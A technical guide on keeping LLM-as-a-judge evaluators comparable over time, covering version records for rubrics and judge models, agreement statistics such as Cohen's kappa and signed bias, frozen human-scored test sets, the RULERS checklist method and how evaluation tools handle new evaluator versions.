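# Keeping automated evaluators tied to rubric versions: versioning, re-anchoring and drift

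## What an automated evaluator measures and why its scores move

An automated evaluator is a language model, with the instructions and software around it, that grades another AI system's output against written criteria. Companies use evaluators to grade chatbots and agents in daily use, and researchers use them to grade open-ended answers, for which no answer key could list every acceptable wording. The literature mostly calls the technique "LLM-as-a-judge" and sometimes calls the grader an "autograder". The technique has spread because human grading is slow and expensive. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, gives what it calls a rough estimate that its best autograder cost less than a thousandth of what non-expert human graders cost, with errors no larger.

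Once an evaluator runs every day, teams start to track its scores over time and treat a fall in the weekly pass rate as a decline in the product. That interpretation is valid only if the evaluator grades the same way throughout, the cases are comparable, and the company still holds the standard being applied.

In this invented example, a company has a support assistant, a chatbot that answers customers' questions about orders, refunds and accounts. An evaluator grades 1,000 of the assistant's replies a week as pass or fail. A reply passes if it meets the three criteria in the rubric: it answers the customer's question, states the company's policy correctly and tells the customer what to do next.

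### The parts of an evaluator

The judge model is the language model that reads a reply and grades it, following a prompt. Dev and colleagues compared five ways of building an autograder and found that the simplest generally had the lowest errors. It used one prompt with a fixed instruction, a fixed scoring scale that describes every level, and two slots for the question and the response. The rubric is part of that prompt but should be treated separately, because it states what the company wants from a reply, which is for the support managers to decide. The rest of the prompt covers how to grade and what format to answer in.

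The main setting is temperature, which controls how random the judge model's choice of words is. Dev and colleagues set it to zero so that repeated runs would give nearly the same grades. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), an audit of 12 judge models on 2,377 school essays, used 0.7 because many deployed systems do.

Ordinary software, called a parser, then turns the judge model's text into a recorded grade. It needs a rule for every output that does not fit the expected format. Sunkavalli's judge models sometimes gave a mark of 100 on a scale that ran in steps of 40, and a fixed rule moved such marks to the nearest legal value, rounding down in a tie. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) reports an experiment in which two judge models debated which of two answers was better. When the software could not read a first-round verdict, it recorded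 a vote for answer A. The debates shifted measured accuracy by as much as 0.317, but the experiment had not stored the raw outputs, so nobody could separate the effect of the debating from that of the fallback rule.

Some judge models may also answer "cannot assess". *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that the same set of judgments gives different agreement figures depending on whether those cases are dropped, counted as fails or kept as a third category.

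Finally, an evaluator may include a score adjustment, such as subtracting a known leniency from the reported pass rate. An evaluator version is one fixed combination of judge model, prompt, rubric text, settings, parser and adjustment. The next section explains how to record it.

### Five sources of movement

Suppose the evaluator passes 74% of replies in March and 68% in April. The drop may come from a change in the support assistant, the rubric, another part of the evaluator, the case stream (the new replies that the evaluator grades), or the human standard that the rubric is meant to express.

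The assistant may have got worse, perhaps because its developers shipped a new model that forgets the next step more often. Most people will assume this is the cause. But a manager may also have tightened the rubric that month, so that any reply about refunds must now state the deadline. Replies that would have passed in March then fail in April with the same wording.

The evaluator's other parts can also move the scores without anyone at the company changing anything. Most teams access their judge model through a provider's interface, and the provider can change the model behind it without announcing it, as Li (2026) notes in *Who Drifted*. Li tested replacing the judge model and making the scoring prompt stricter, and both moved the scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) cites earlier reports of such instability in production, and the section on replacing the judge model gives the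 sizes of the measured shifts. Parsing failures alone can also lower the pass rate. If the judge model starts to put its verdict inside a longer explanation, the parser may fail to find the verdict in 8% of outputs. If the fallback rule records those outputs as fails, a 74% pass rate falls to 0.92 × 74%, or 68%.

The average score can also move when neither the assistant nor the evaluator has changed. Suppose the assistant passes on 90% of password questions and 50% of refund disputes. If 60% of the questions are about passwords and the rest are refund disputes, the average is 74%. The company then adds a password-reset button to its website, and the share of password questions drops to 45%. The average falls to 68%, even though the assistant handles both kinds of question as well as before.

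A rubric is an attempt to write down what qualified people in the company count as a good reply, and that standard shifts when they change their minds or the policy changes. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) notes that a score fitted to an early version of a policy may drift away from a later one. Often the evaluator's raw output stays the same, so the pass rate reflects a standard the company no longer holds. The reported rate does move when human grades are part of the calculation. If the team corrects it each month by the gap between the evaluator's scores and reviewers' grades on a sample, and the reviewers have become six points stricter, the reported rate drops by six points.

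Every one of these routes ends at 68%, so the team cannot tell from the average which one occurred. It also needs a record of what changed and when, the pass rate split by type of question, or the April evaluator's grades on the March replies. A frozen set, which is a fixed collection of cases with recorded human scores, lets the team make that last kind of comparison at any time.

Real causes can also occur together and cancel out. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts job interviews, using 2,611 recordings that human reviewers scored between March and August 2026. One reviewer worked throughout the period, and a second, who joined in May, scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower. From early May to early August, the raw average rose by only 0.13 standard deviations. After adjustment for the reviewers' severity, the rise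 was 0.48, most of which had been offset by the stricter reviewer's share of the scoring. Over the whole period the raw trend was flat, and a manager reading it would have concluded that months of engineering had not improved the agent.

The graders in that study were people, but the same arithmetic applies to automated evaluators, and Zhang and Esposito count each version of a judge model as one more rater. They could separate the reviewers' effect on the scores from the agent's only because the reviewers overlapped. They could not separate the agent's effect from other changes, such as the share of software jobs among the interviews, which rose from 17% to 27% during the spring, or the drop in applicants who came through referrals from June. If both reviewers' standards drifted together, the scores would look the same as if the agent had changed, and no analysis of those scores could rule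 that out. The study is a working paper about one firm, and the gap between the two reviewers varied between 0.53 and 0.90, so the corrected figures are approximate. The direction of the change seems reliable, since the long-serving reviewer's scores alone show the same rise.

### Measuring agreement with human graders

To find out how an evaluator's scores compare with the human standard, people grade some of the same cases. For example, support specialists might grade 200 replies that the evaluator has also graded.

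| | Evaluator: pass | Evaluator: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human: pass | 130 | 10 | 140 |
| Human: fail | 18 | 42 | 60 |
| Total | 148 | 52 | 200 |

The disagreement rate is the share of cases on which the evaluator's grade differs from the human grade, here 28 out of 200, or 14%. Signed bias is the evaluator's pass rate minus the human pass rate, here 74% minus 70%, or +4 points. A positive bias means the evaluator is more lenient than the human graders. If the 28 errors were split evenly, with 14 in each direction, the bias would be zero but the disagreement rate would still be 14%. With 200 cases, the sampling error for both measures is about five points either way, so the actual split of 18 wrong passes and 10 wrong fails could be due to chance.

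Bias matters most to anyone who plots pass rates, because it directly shifts the plotted rate, and correlation doesn't measure it. Sunkavalli's 12 judge models all correlated with human essay marks at between 0.47 and 0.56, but the harshest and most lenient differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. For this reason, *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, reports the absolute size of errors alongside its correlations. On graded scales, the equivalent of signed bias is the mean difference between the evaluator's scores and the human scores, which *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) calls the judge's offset.

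Bias can also differ by criterion. Zhang and Esposito's stricter reviewer scored the agent's response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than the other reviewer did, and the structure of the conversation only 0.13 lower, but flagged fewer critical failures. Subtracting a single leniency figure would not have removed most of these differences.

The 86% agreement in the table sounds better than it is, because 70% comes free: an evaluator that passed every reply without reading it would agree with the specialists on all 140 replies they passed. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected from two graders who have the same pass rates but grade independently of each other. Such graders would both pass 0.70 × 0.74 = 0.518 of the cases and both fail 0.30 × 0.26 = 0.078, so the expected agreement is 0.596. Then

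κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.86 − 0.596) / (1 − 0.596) = 0.65.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The evaluator that passes everything scores exactly 0.

Published checks of judge models show the same gap between raw agreement and kappa. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge model and human annotators agreed on 89.3% of 664 rubric items, with a kappa of 0.76. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, cites a study with 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judge models on MT-Bench, a set of human preferences between chatbot answers, and report that 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Part of that last gap probably arises because their raw figure excludes pairs that humans called a tie.

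Kappa responds only weakly to bias. Rao and Callison-Burch prove that the usual correlation coefficients are all equal on pass/fail data, and that kappa is smaller than them in absolute value only when the two pass rates differ. In the table above, the correlation is 0.657 and kappa is 0.653, so four points of leniency put kappa only 0.004 below the correlation. That is a good reason to report bias separately.

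Kappa and the disagreement rate can also lead to opposite conclusions about whether agreement has improved. Kappa equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, here 1 − 0.14/0.404. If the support assistant improves until the specialists pass 90% of its replies and the evaluator doesn't change, the evaluator still fails about 7% of the replies that humans pass and passes 30% of the ones they fail. In a new sample of 200 replies, after rounding, the human and the evaluator both pass 167 and both fail 14, only the human passes 13, and only the evaluator passes 6.

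| | Humans pass 70% | Humans pass 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | 14% | 9.5% |
| Expected disagreement | 40.4% | 20.8% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Signed bias | +4 points | −3.5 points |

The evaluator didn't change, but its disagreement rate with the specialists fell by a third and its kappa got worse. The disagreement rate fell because the evaluator is weak on bad replies and there are now fewer of them. Kappa compares actual disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance. Two graders who pass nearly everything agree mostly by chance, so the expected disagreement fell by half, more than the actual disagreement did, and kappa dropped. An evaluator that passed every reply without reading it would now disagree with the specialists on 10% of cases, only slightly more than the real one does. The bias also changed sign, because good replies wrongly failed now outnumber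 bad replies wrongly passed.

The effect is extreme when labels are very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) tested how well judge models detect coding agents overstepping their permissions. Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 for unauthorised file reading but about −0.01 for tampering with the system environment, where violations were so rare that a few disagreements determined the result. Human graders show the same pattern. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered yes to one question in only 11.8% of cases. Their kappa was 0.411, while Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that depends less on how rare an answer is, was 0.846 on the same answers. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) therefore reports raw agreement alongside the corrected figures. Keeping the full two-by-two table is safest, because anyone can recompute all of these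 measures from it.

When a rubric has several criteria, kappa also depends on whether it is computed over all decisions together or averaged across criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy criterion that applies to 80% of items, with a kappa of 0.9, and a hard one that applies to 5%, with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives a kappa near 0.85, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55. For the support assistant, the pooled kappa could be high even if the evaluator seldom notices a misstated refund policy.

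If the company graded replies from 1 to 4 instead, plain kappa would treat a 3 against a 4 the same as a 1 against a 4. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of the distance, so a difference of one level counts 1, two levels 4 and three levels 9. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the observed weighted disagreement to the weighted disagreement expected from independent graders. On a two-level scale it is the same as plain kappa. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for scientific assistants, follows the usual practice of using plain kappa for yes/no measures and the quadratic version for graded ones.

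A constant offset lowers weighted kappa but not correlation. If an evaluator always grades exactly one level below the humans, and the human grades have a standard deviation of one level, the correlation is 1.0. The average squared difference is 1, compared with the 3 expected by chance, so quadratic weighted kappa is 0.67. That value shows that the grades disagree but not in which direction, so the signed difference should be reported here too.

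### The human ceiling

Two specialists who grade the same replies under the same rubric will disagree on some of them. The human ceiling is the level of agreement among qualified people on the same cases. An evaluator's 14% disagreement with human graders means little until somebody has measured that ceiling.

Suppose two specialists each misjudge 5% of cases, independently, compared with the verdict the company would reach after a full discussion. They disagree with each other on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of cases. An evaluator that always reached the fully discussed verdict would still disagree with each specialist on 5%. To have zero disagreement with one specialist, it would have to reproduce that person's errors. The most likely explanation would be that someone tuned it on the cases used for the check, so zero disagreement is a reason to look for that kind of leak.

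The word "ceiling" is slightly misleading, because a consistent evaluator can agree with people more closely than they agree with one another. The same sum shows this, since 5% is lower than 9.5%. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, repeats a warning from earlier work against treating human agreement as a hard limit on performance. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three annotators labelled each of 1,994 items and reached an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. A few of the 54 judge models scored slightly higher, up to 0.813.

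The ceiling set by human agreement depends on the cases and the rubric, and it varies a great deal. On PandaLM, a set of comparisons between answers, Yang and colleagues measured a human kappa of 0.920, while their best judge model reached 0.753 and clearly had room to improve. On a 200-item slice of the Judge's Verdict material, the human figure was only 0.562 and the best judge model reached 0.620. The second result would look weaker to someone who saw only the judge models' scores. *SCICONVBENCH* found its judge models least reliable on the measures where its human raters had disagreed most, which suggests that the criteria were part of the problem.

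Who the human graders are and how many grade each item also matter. Dev and colleagues had three administrative assistants score school essays, and a GPT-4.1 autograder came about three percentage points closer to the experts' scores than the assistants did. A human ceiling based on those assistants would have been too low. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, a single annotator's grade had a reliability of 0.571, below the usual threshold for trusting such data, while the average of a panel had 0.802. The two figures come from different coefficients, but averaging grades clearly gives a steadier reference for checking an evaluator.

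Agreement among several judge models is easy to measure, but it cannot replace comparison with reference labels or human grades. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judge models' average quadratic weighted kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.70 with one another and from 0.18 to 0.53 with the reference labels. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clearer rubric wording made judge models agree more with each other but did not bring them closer to the human graders.

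## Recording and pinning an evaluator version

To compare March's pass rate with April's, a team has to know which evaluator produced each figure. It needs to record every part of the evaluator under a version number and store that number with each grade. It also needs to pin the evaluator, which means the software keeps running that exact version until somebody decides to change it.

### The version record

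The record should hold the full text of the rubric and a hash of that text. A hash is a short string computed from the text, and changing a single character of the text gives a different hash. Two people can compare hashes to check that they have the same rubric, but nobody can recover the text from a hash, so the team keeps both. The record should also hold the full text and a hash of the rest of the prompt.

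Worked examples, which are sample replies with their correct grades, belong to the rubric version but deserve their own line in the record because they can change unnoticed. LangChain's *OnlineLlmEvaluator*, a reference page for its evaluation tool LangSmith, lists fields for the saved prompt version, a dataset of corrections and a number of examples. These fields suggest the tool can draw examples from reviewers' corrections. If so, the prompt sent to the judge model may change every time a reviewer corrects a grade, while the recorded prompt version stays the same.

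The record should identify the judge model by the most specific name the provider offers, usually a snapshot with a date in its name. A team that runs the model itself can record a hash of the weights. The example in Arize's *Create evaluator version* documentation names the judge model only as "gpt-4o", and OpenAI has served several snapshots under that name. Some tools also let users leave the model blank. In OpenObserve's *LLM Evaluations*, a scorer without a named model uses the provider's default, so changing the default changes the evaluator.

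The decoding settings include temperature, any limit on output length and the number of runs per case. *Judge Calibration*, a guide to the testing tool Attest, describes an option to run the judge model up to 16 times and take the median. A median of five runs is a different evaluator from a single run, even with the same prompt and model. Arize has a setting to use function calling "if available", which makes the model return its answer in fixed fields. The same setting can therefore produce different output formats with different models, and the record should state which format the team got.

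The parser needs a version number and a fully documented fallback rule. When Li regraded old answers with a stricter prompt, the provider's content filter blocked three of 1,498 items in one dataset and one in the other, so Li kept their earlier scores. Keeping four old scores hardly matters, but if the filter had blocked hundreds of items, the old scores would have hidden much of the change.

The aggregation rule, which combines the verdicts on individual criteria into one grade, can matter more than any of these settings. If replies meet each of three criteria 90% of the time, independently, then 73% of replies meet all three and 97% meet at least two.

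The remaining entries tie the evaluator to human grades. A calibration map, if there is one, is valid only for the evaluator the team fitted it on. The frozen set also needs a version number, because adding or removing cases changes the agreement figure. Some tools support this directly, such as the evaluation software from Fiddler, a monitoring company, where each dataset object now represents one version of the dataset.

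Here is a complete record for the invented support assistant in March.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Evaluator version | 2.1.6, in use from 2 March 2026 |
| Rubric | Version 2.1, three criteria, hash 9f2c41ab |
| Prompt | Full text on file, hash 51d0e7c3 |
| Worked examples | Six replies in fixed order, none from the frozen set, hash e4b80a16 |
| Judge model | judge-large-2026-01-15, through the provider's interface |
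| Decoding settings | Temperature 0, one run per reply, free-text output |
| Parser and fallback rule | Parser 1.4; one retry, then "unreadable", which counts as neither pass nor fail |
| Aggregation | A reply passes if it meets all three criteria |
| Calibration map | None, because the measured leniency is within sampling error |
| Frozen set | Version 2, 200 replies |
| Agreement on the frozen set | 86%, kappa 0.65, bias +4 points |
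| Reason for this version | New judge model |

Each grade then carries a stamp:

```
Reply 48213, 17 March 2026: FAIL
  question answered: yes | policy correct: no | next step: yes
  evaluator 2.1.6 | frozen set 2: 86% agreement, kappa 0.65
  judge model named in the response: judge-large-2026-01-15
  parser: read at first attempt | raw output: saved
```

The stamp gives the model name returned with the response, which can differ from the name the team requested. It also points to the saved raw output, so the team can later apply a corrected parser without paying for new grades. Attest prints a similar stamp on every failed check, with the judge model, the rubric version, a hash of the prompt and the latest agreement with human labels. *MOSS* (2026), a monitoring system for search and recommendation, adds a line to a permanent history file on each run for each strategy it monitors. The line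 gives the time, the judge's identity, the mean and median scores and the number of cases.

Software can also enforce versioning. Attest rejects a custom rubric that has no version, and Li's code raises an error if someone requests a prompt version that is not in its registry.

### A numbering rule

Most evaluation tools number versions 1, 2, 3. This shows the order of the changes but not what changed, which determines the checks needed. A three-part number can record this. In 2.1.6, the 2 is the meaning number, which goes up when the meaning of a criterion changes. The 1 is the wording number, which goes up when the text changes but the meaning does not. These two numbers identify the rubric version. The 6 is the grader number, which goes up when any other part of the evaluator changes, including the judge model. The wording number restarts at zero whenever the meaning number goes up, but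 the grader number never restarts.

| Change | New version | Human scores on the frozen set | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies about refunds must now state the deadline | 3.0.6 | Out of date for the policy criterion | Specialists score the frozen set again |
| "Answers the customer's question" becomes "answers what the customer asked" | 3.1.6 | Still valid | Specialists confirm that the meaning is the same, then the evaluator regrades the frozen set |
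| New judge model | 3.1.7 | Still valid | The evaluator regrades the frozen set, and the team compares the result with the human scores and the old model's grades |

Anyone looking at a chart can tell from the version numbers whether the human standard stayed the same. For example, it changed between 2.1.6 and 3.0.6 but not between 3.0.6 and 3.1.7. Later sections explain how to re-anchor after a change of meaning and how to replace a judge model.

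To decide whether a change affects meaning, the team should look for a reply whose correct grade differs between the old text and the new. Suppose an editor changes "tells the customer what to do next" to "states the next step" only to shorten it. A reply that ends "we will email you tomorrow" fails under the old text because it gives the customer nothing to do, but passes under the new text because it states the next step, so the edit changed the meaning.

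The rule's weakness is that somebody has to judge whether an edit changes the rubric's meaning or only its wording, and calling it a wording change avoids the need for new human scores. As a safeguard, two specialists can grade 30 borderline replies under both the old and new rubric texts. Thirty replies will reveal only a large shift, so the team should raise the meaning number whenever it is in doubt.

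Attest's approach is cruder. It files each agreement figure under the rubric's name, its version and a hash of the prompt, and any new rubric version voids the old figures. Voiding them is right even when only the wording changes, because the judge model may grade differently with the new text, though the human labels behind the figures remain usable in that case. However, the figures are not filed by judge model, so a kappa measured with one model could appear beside grades from another. Attest advises recalibrating after a model upgrade, but someone has to remember to do it.

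A check is worth running even when only the wording changes. In *Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem*, a paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Zhu used several versions of a judge prompt to grade the same saved model outputs. On eight outputs from Gemini, with ChatGPT as the judge model, the mean score out of 10 was 0.0 under version 0 of the judge prompt, 8.0 under version 1 and 10.0 under version 2. The judge marked all eight outputs as lacking the required three-part structure under version 0, and none under the later versions. Because the outputs were identical, the whole difference came from the evaluator. Eight outputs from one pairing of models are too few to show how common such jumps are, but they show that editing a judge prompt can completely reverse a result.

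Zhu also edited the prompts that produced the outputs. When these prompts implied the three-part structure instead of demanding it, the number of outputs without the structure rose from 8 of 48 to 34 of 48, and the mean score fell from 7.69 to 2.75. The same baseline judge prompt graded both groups. If that prompt was version 0, as the numbering suggests, the 34 failures include the eight Gemini outputs. Under version 1, there would have been at most 26 failures if the other verdicts stayed the same. The increase would still be large, but its size depends on the judge version. Zhu therefore advises against pooling results across judge versions.

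In a milder example from *MOSS*, changing the format of the prompt or the response moved AUC by about 0.04 with OpenAI's o3 as the judge. AUC measures how well scores separate good cases from bad ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The same guidance made GPT-5 and Gemini materially worse as judges.

### RULERS: fixing how the judge reads the rubric

Even with a pinned rubric, the judge model has to interpret terms like "adequate evidence" or "well organised" again for every case. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a system intended to fix those interpretations once. A language model turns the rubric into a detailed checklist, which is then used for every later case.

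The first stage produces a "bundle". For a set of school essays, each with one overall mark from 1 to 6, the bundle had four traits, such as the quality of the evidence, and 20 checklist items, such as "states a clear position responding to the prompt". It also had descriptions of the score levels and rules on what evidence each item needs. The software saves the bundle as a file, computes its hash and reuses it unchanged for every essay.

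Locking is necessary because the language model doesn't write the same checklist twice. Hong and colleagues compiled each rubric three times. Every checklist had 20 items, almost all supported by the rubric, but the types of evidence they called for varied widely. For a rubric on summaries, an average of 11.7 items called for a quotation from a single sentence, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Two teams that start from the same rubric could therefore end up with noticeably different evaluators. The hash in the version record should cover the compiled checklist as well as the managers' rubric.

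In the second stage, the software numbers the sentences of the text, and the judge model marks each item 0 for absent, 1 for partly present or 2 for clearly present. The model must quote its evidence and give the sentence number, and a program checks that the quotation occurs there word for word. This check catches invented quotations, but it can't establish that a genuine quotation supports the verdict. Some items need a longer passage or a judgement of the whole text, and where no quotation could settle an item, the system lowers its confidence or flags the case for a person.

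The software then scores each trait by dividing its total marks by the maximum and mapping the result linearly onto the scale. If a trait has five items with marks of 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0, the total is 6 out of 10, and on a scale from 1 to 6 that gives 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.

The third stage is a calibration map fitted on 200 cases with human scores. A regression combines the trait scores, their squares and products, and some signals of uncertainty into one number. The software then converts this number to a human score by rank, so a text whose number is higher than 70% of those in the calibration cases receives the score at the 70th percentile of the human scores. The map stays fixed after fitting. It corrects for a judge model that is harsher than people or avoids the ends of the scale, but it applies to only one combination of judge model and bundle.

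Hong and colleagues tested RULERS on four datasets with four judge models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. The models all date from 2024, so the size of the gains may not carry over to current ones. RULERS had the highest quadratic weighted kappa in 14 of the 16 combinations of dataset and model. On SummHF, a set of human-rated summaries, it lost to CheckEval, an earlier checklist method, with both Llama models. CheckEval scored 0.259 to RULERS's 0.206 with the smaller model and 0.461 to 0.445 with the larger one. Two of RULERS's 14 wins, both on WebNLG, a set of short texts written from structured data, were by less than 0.01, which is smaller than the standard error.

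The main comparison also gave RULERS an advantage, because it was the only method calibrated on 200 human scores. Hong and colleagues therefore gave the other methods the same calibration, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge model. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa on texts outside the calibration set. "Single score" means the judge model read the rubric and gave one overall score.

| Dataset | Single score | Single score, calibrated | CheckEval, calibrated | RULERS |
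|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP 2.0 (school essays) | 0.458 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.708 |
| DREsS (essays by learners of English) | 0.240 | 0.345 | 0.328 | 0.529 |
| SummHF (summaries) | 0.328 | 0.366 | 0.389 | 0.398 |
| WebNLG (texts from data) | 0.492 | 0.561 | 0.582 | 0.614 |

Calibration accounts for about a third of the gain over a single score on the two essay sets, and slightly more than half on the other two. RULERS's lead over calibrated CheckEval on SummHF is too small to be meaningful. With only 100 calibration cases, RULERS did worse on SummHF than either calibrated alternative. A team with few human scores might do as well with a simple prompt and a calibration map as with RULERS.

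Even the large gains on essays may have little to do with locking, because the RULERS regression used several trait scores while the rivals' regression used only one final score. A more direct test removed the locked bundle and had the judge model interpret the raw rubric each time. Kappa fell by 0.02 to 0.07, depending on the dataset. Each drop was less than twice the standard error of the unlocked version, so none is convincing alone, but kappa fell on all four datasets.

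A locked checklist is useful for comparing scores over time, whether or not it improves kappa, because it can't change from one month to the next. Hong and colleagues reordered and paraphrased the rubric and found that agreement with human scores stayed relatively stable. They did not test the same bundle over months or across successive judge models. The method also uses 4,812 tokens per school essay, compared with 1,421 for a single score, and a vague rubric produces a vague checklist.

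### What evaluation tools do when someone saves a new version

Recording the evaluator version does little good if the tool switches versions automatically. In Langfuse, a tool for monitoring and evaluating language-model applications, an evaluator defines how to grade, and a rule selects which incoming replies to grade. Marlies (2026) explained in *Manage LLM-as-a-Judge evaluators via the API* that, in the April 2026 API, creating an evaluator under an existing name produced its next version, and active rules moved to that version automatically.

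The interface Langfuse introduced in August identifies evaluators by a permanent ID instead of a name, but rules still "always use the latest version" (Wochinger, 2026, *Manage evaluators with the stable API*). None of the release titles in Langfuse's *Changelog* from late July to mid-November announces a way to tie a rule to an older version.

A weekly chart can mislead when the evaluator changes mid-week. Suppose the refund-deadline rule takes effect in the middle of a week and lowers the pass rate from 74% to 68%. If the old evaluator scores half of that week's replies and the new one scores the rest, the week averages 71%. The chart then shows 74%, 71% and 68% in successive weeks, as if the assistant were slowly getting worse, when a single edit caused the whole decline.

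Langfuse users can avoid this by creating a separate evaluator for each new version instead of updating the old one. A rule can trigger several evaluators, and since August they can run on the same sample of replies, so users can run the old and new versions together for a few weeks. Langfuse can also run an evaluator on past data. *Core Concepts* gives a limit of six months and 25,000 observations, which covers 25 weeks of the support assistant's graded replies. Since October, scheduled exports can include the evaluator behind each score, but only if the user turns that option on.

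To return to an earlier evaluator version in Langfuse, the user restores it as a draft and saves it as a new version, as Wochinger describes in *Restore evaluator versions* (2026). If version 3 is a restored copy of version 1, the two have different numbers, and only matching hashes show that they are the same evaluator. Teams should also keep their records outside the tool, because Langfuse (2026) lets users delete an evaluator template with all its versions in one step, although it blocks the deletion while anything still uses the template.

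Other tools offer more control. OpenObserve lets each evaluation job either follow the latest version of a scorer or stay on a specific one. In HoneyHive, a saved version grades nothing until someone deploys it, and the user sees how it differs from the deployed version before saving. A rollback redeploys the old version under its old number, so the same number may cover two separate periods. Respan's *Retrieve evaluator version* describes committed versions that nobody can edit, and a user can request one by adding its number to the evaluator's ID where the interface supports it. In Arize, nobody can overwrite an old version, and every new one needs a message describing the change, which is a convenient place for the three-part number. The new version immediately becomes the latest.

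Pinning the evaluator version is the better default for a tracked score. Following the latest version makes sense while a team is still drafting its rubric and nobody is comparing results from week to week.

### Where pinning stops working

A team that rents its judge model does not control it, which limits what the team can pin. The most common mistake is to pin an alias, a general model name that the provider can point at a newer model. tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, describes providers as moving aliases regularly, though it is weak evidence for how often this happens. A team can guard against such changes with little effort by requesting the dated snapshot, if there is one, and storing the model name returned with each response.

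Customers can't inspect the weights, so they have to trust the provider that a dated snapshot hasn't changed. The service also has parts outside the model, such as the content filter that blocked four of Li's items. A provider could tighten that filter without changing the model, and the evaluator would then return fewer grades under the same version number. Only regular regrading of the frozen set, which a later section explains, can reveal such changes.

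Providers also retire snapshots. After the shutdown date, nobody can run evaluator 2.1.6 on a new reply, even with a complete record. The team should enter the retirement date in the record as soon as the provider announces it. Before that date, it should run the old evaluator once more on the frozen set and on some recent replies, and save the raw outputs so that it can still compare a successor with the old evaluator after the shutdown. Evaluation tools also retire their own interfaces. Langfuse set 16 November 2026 as the end date for an interface it had introduced that April.

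Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A team can download the weights, record their hash and keep a copy that no provider can alter or withdraw. Half of the RULERS results came from Llama models. Anyone who keeps those weights can rerun the same judges, but rerunning the GPT-4o judges depends on how long OpenAI serves the snapshots. With RULERS, the larger Llama model's agreement matched or slightly exceeded GPT-4o's on all four datasets, for example 0.718 against 0.712 on the school essays.

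Pinned weights don't guarantee identical grades. The software that runs the model and the precision of its arithmetic can change which word the model produces when two are almost equally likely, and that can flip a borderline verdict even at temperature 0. The record should include the version of that software, the numerical precision and the type of hardware. The team also has to pay for the machines and maintain them, and its judge model will fall further behind newer ones every year. Those drawbacks may be acceptable for a score that has to stay comparable over several years.

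## Building the frozen set of human-scored cases

The version record for evaluator 2.1.6 lists 86% agreement with specialists on a frozen set of 200 replies. How much that figure means depends on where the replies came from, who scored them and whether anyone had already used them to improve the evaluator.

### Choosing the cases

The team should start with a random sample of the assistant's real replies, spread over several weeks so that one unusual day doesn't dominate. Replies that customers complained about are easier to collect, but they contain far too many failures. For grading, each case needs the customer's messages, the reply and the company's policy as it stood that day. Without the old policy text, nobody can check a year later whether the reply stated the policy correctly.

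A random sample may include very few replies of a rare but important type. The team can therefore divide replies into groups (strata) by question type and score level, and sample each group separately. No human has scored the replies yet, so the team has to use the current evaluator's grade as the score level. Testing organisations face a similar choice when they select old exam answers to rescore. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, list three usual designs: equal numbers from each score level, numbers in proportion to how common each level was, and a mixture. Equal numbers measure the rare levels better, while proportional numbers describe normal use directly.

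The team should also add replies that are close to the line between pass and fail, such as one that gives the right refund policy but only hints at the next step. Evaluator versions are most likely to differ on these, so they reveal a change sooner. Picking them by a rule that software can apply to every reply, such as disagreement between two judge models, also shows how common borderline replies are in normal use, which the team will need to know later. However, this rule favours replies that are hard for those two models, and a future judge model may make mistakes on different ones. Borderline cases should therefore supplement the random sample rather than replace it.

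### Scoring and freezing

At least two specialists independently score each reply against the rubric, without seeing the evaluator's grade. A specialist who sees "fail" on the screen may look for reasons to fail the reply, which would raise the agreement figure without improving the evaluator. TIMSS, an international mathematics and science test for school pupils, also requires that when two people score an answer to check consistency, neither knows the other's score (Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues, 2024, *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*).

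When the specialists disagree on a reply, they discuss it or a third person decides, and the result is the adjudicated score. The two specialists in the earlier example, who each misjudge 5% of replies, would disagree on about 19 of 200 replies. They would both make the same mistake on only one reply in 400, but more often if they share a misunderstanding of the policy, so a supervisor should also check a few of the cases where they agree.

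The team compares the evaluator with the adjudicated scores, but it also has to keep both raw scores, with each scorer's name and the date. Without these records, it can't calculate the human ceiling or see whether one specialist is stricter than the rest.

The team then freezes the cases, all the scores, each stratum's share of normal use, and the rubric version that the specialists applied. One version number and one hash cover the whole package. If somebody later finds a wrong score, the team corrects it in a new version of the set and recalculates agreement for any older evaluator it still wants to compare.

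### Strict and lenient graders

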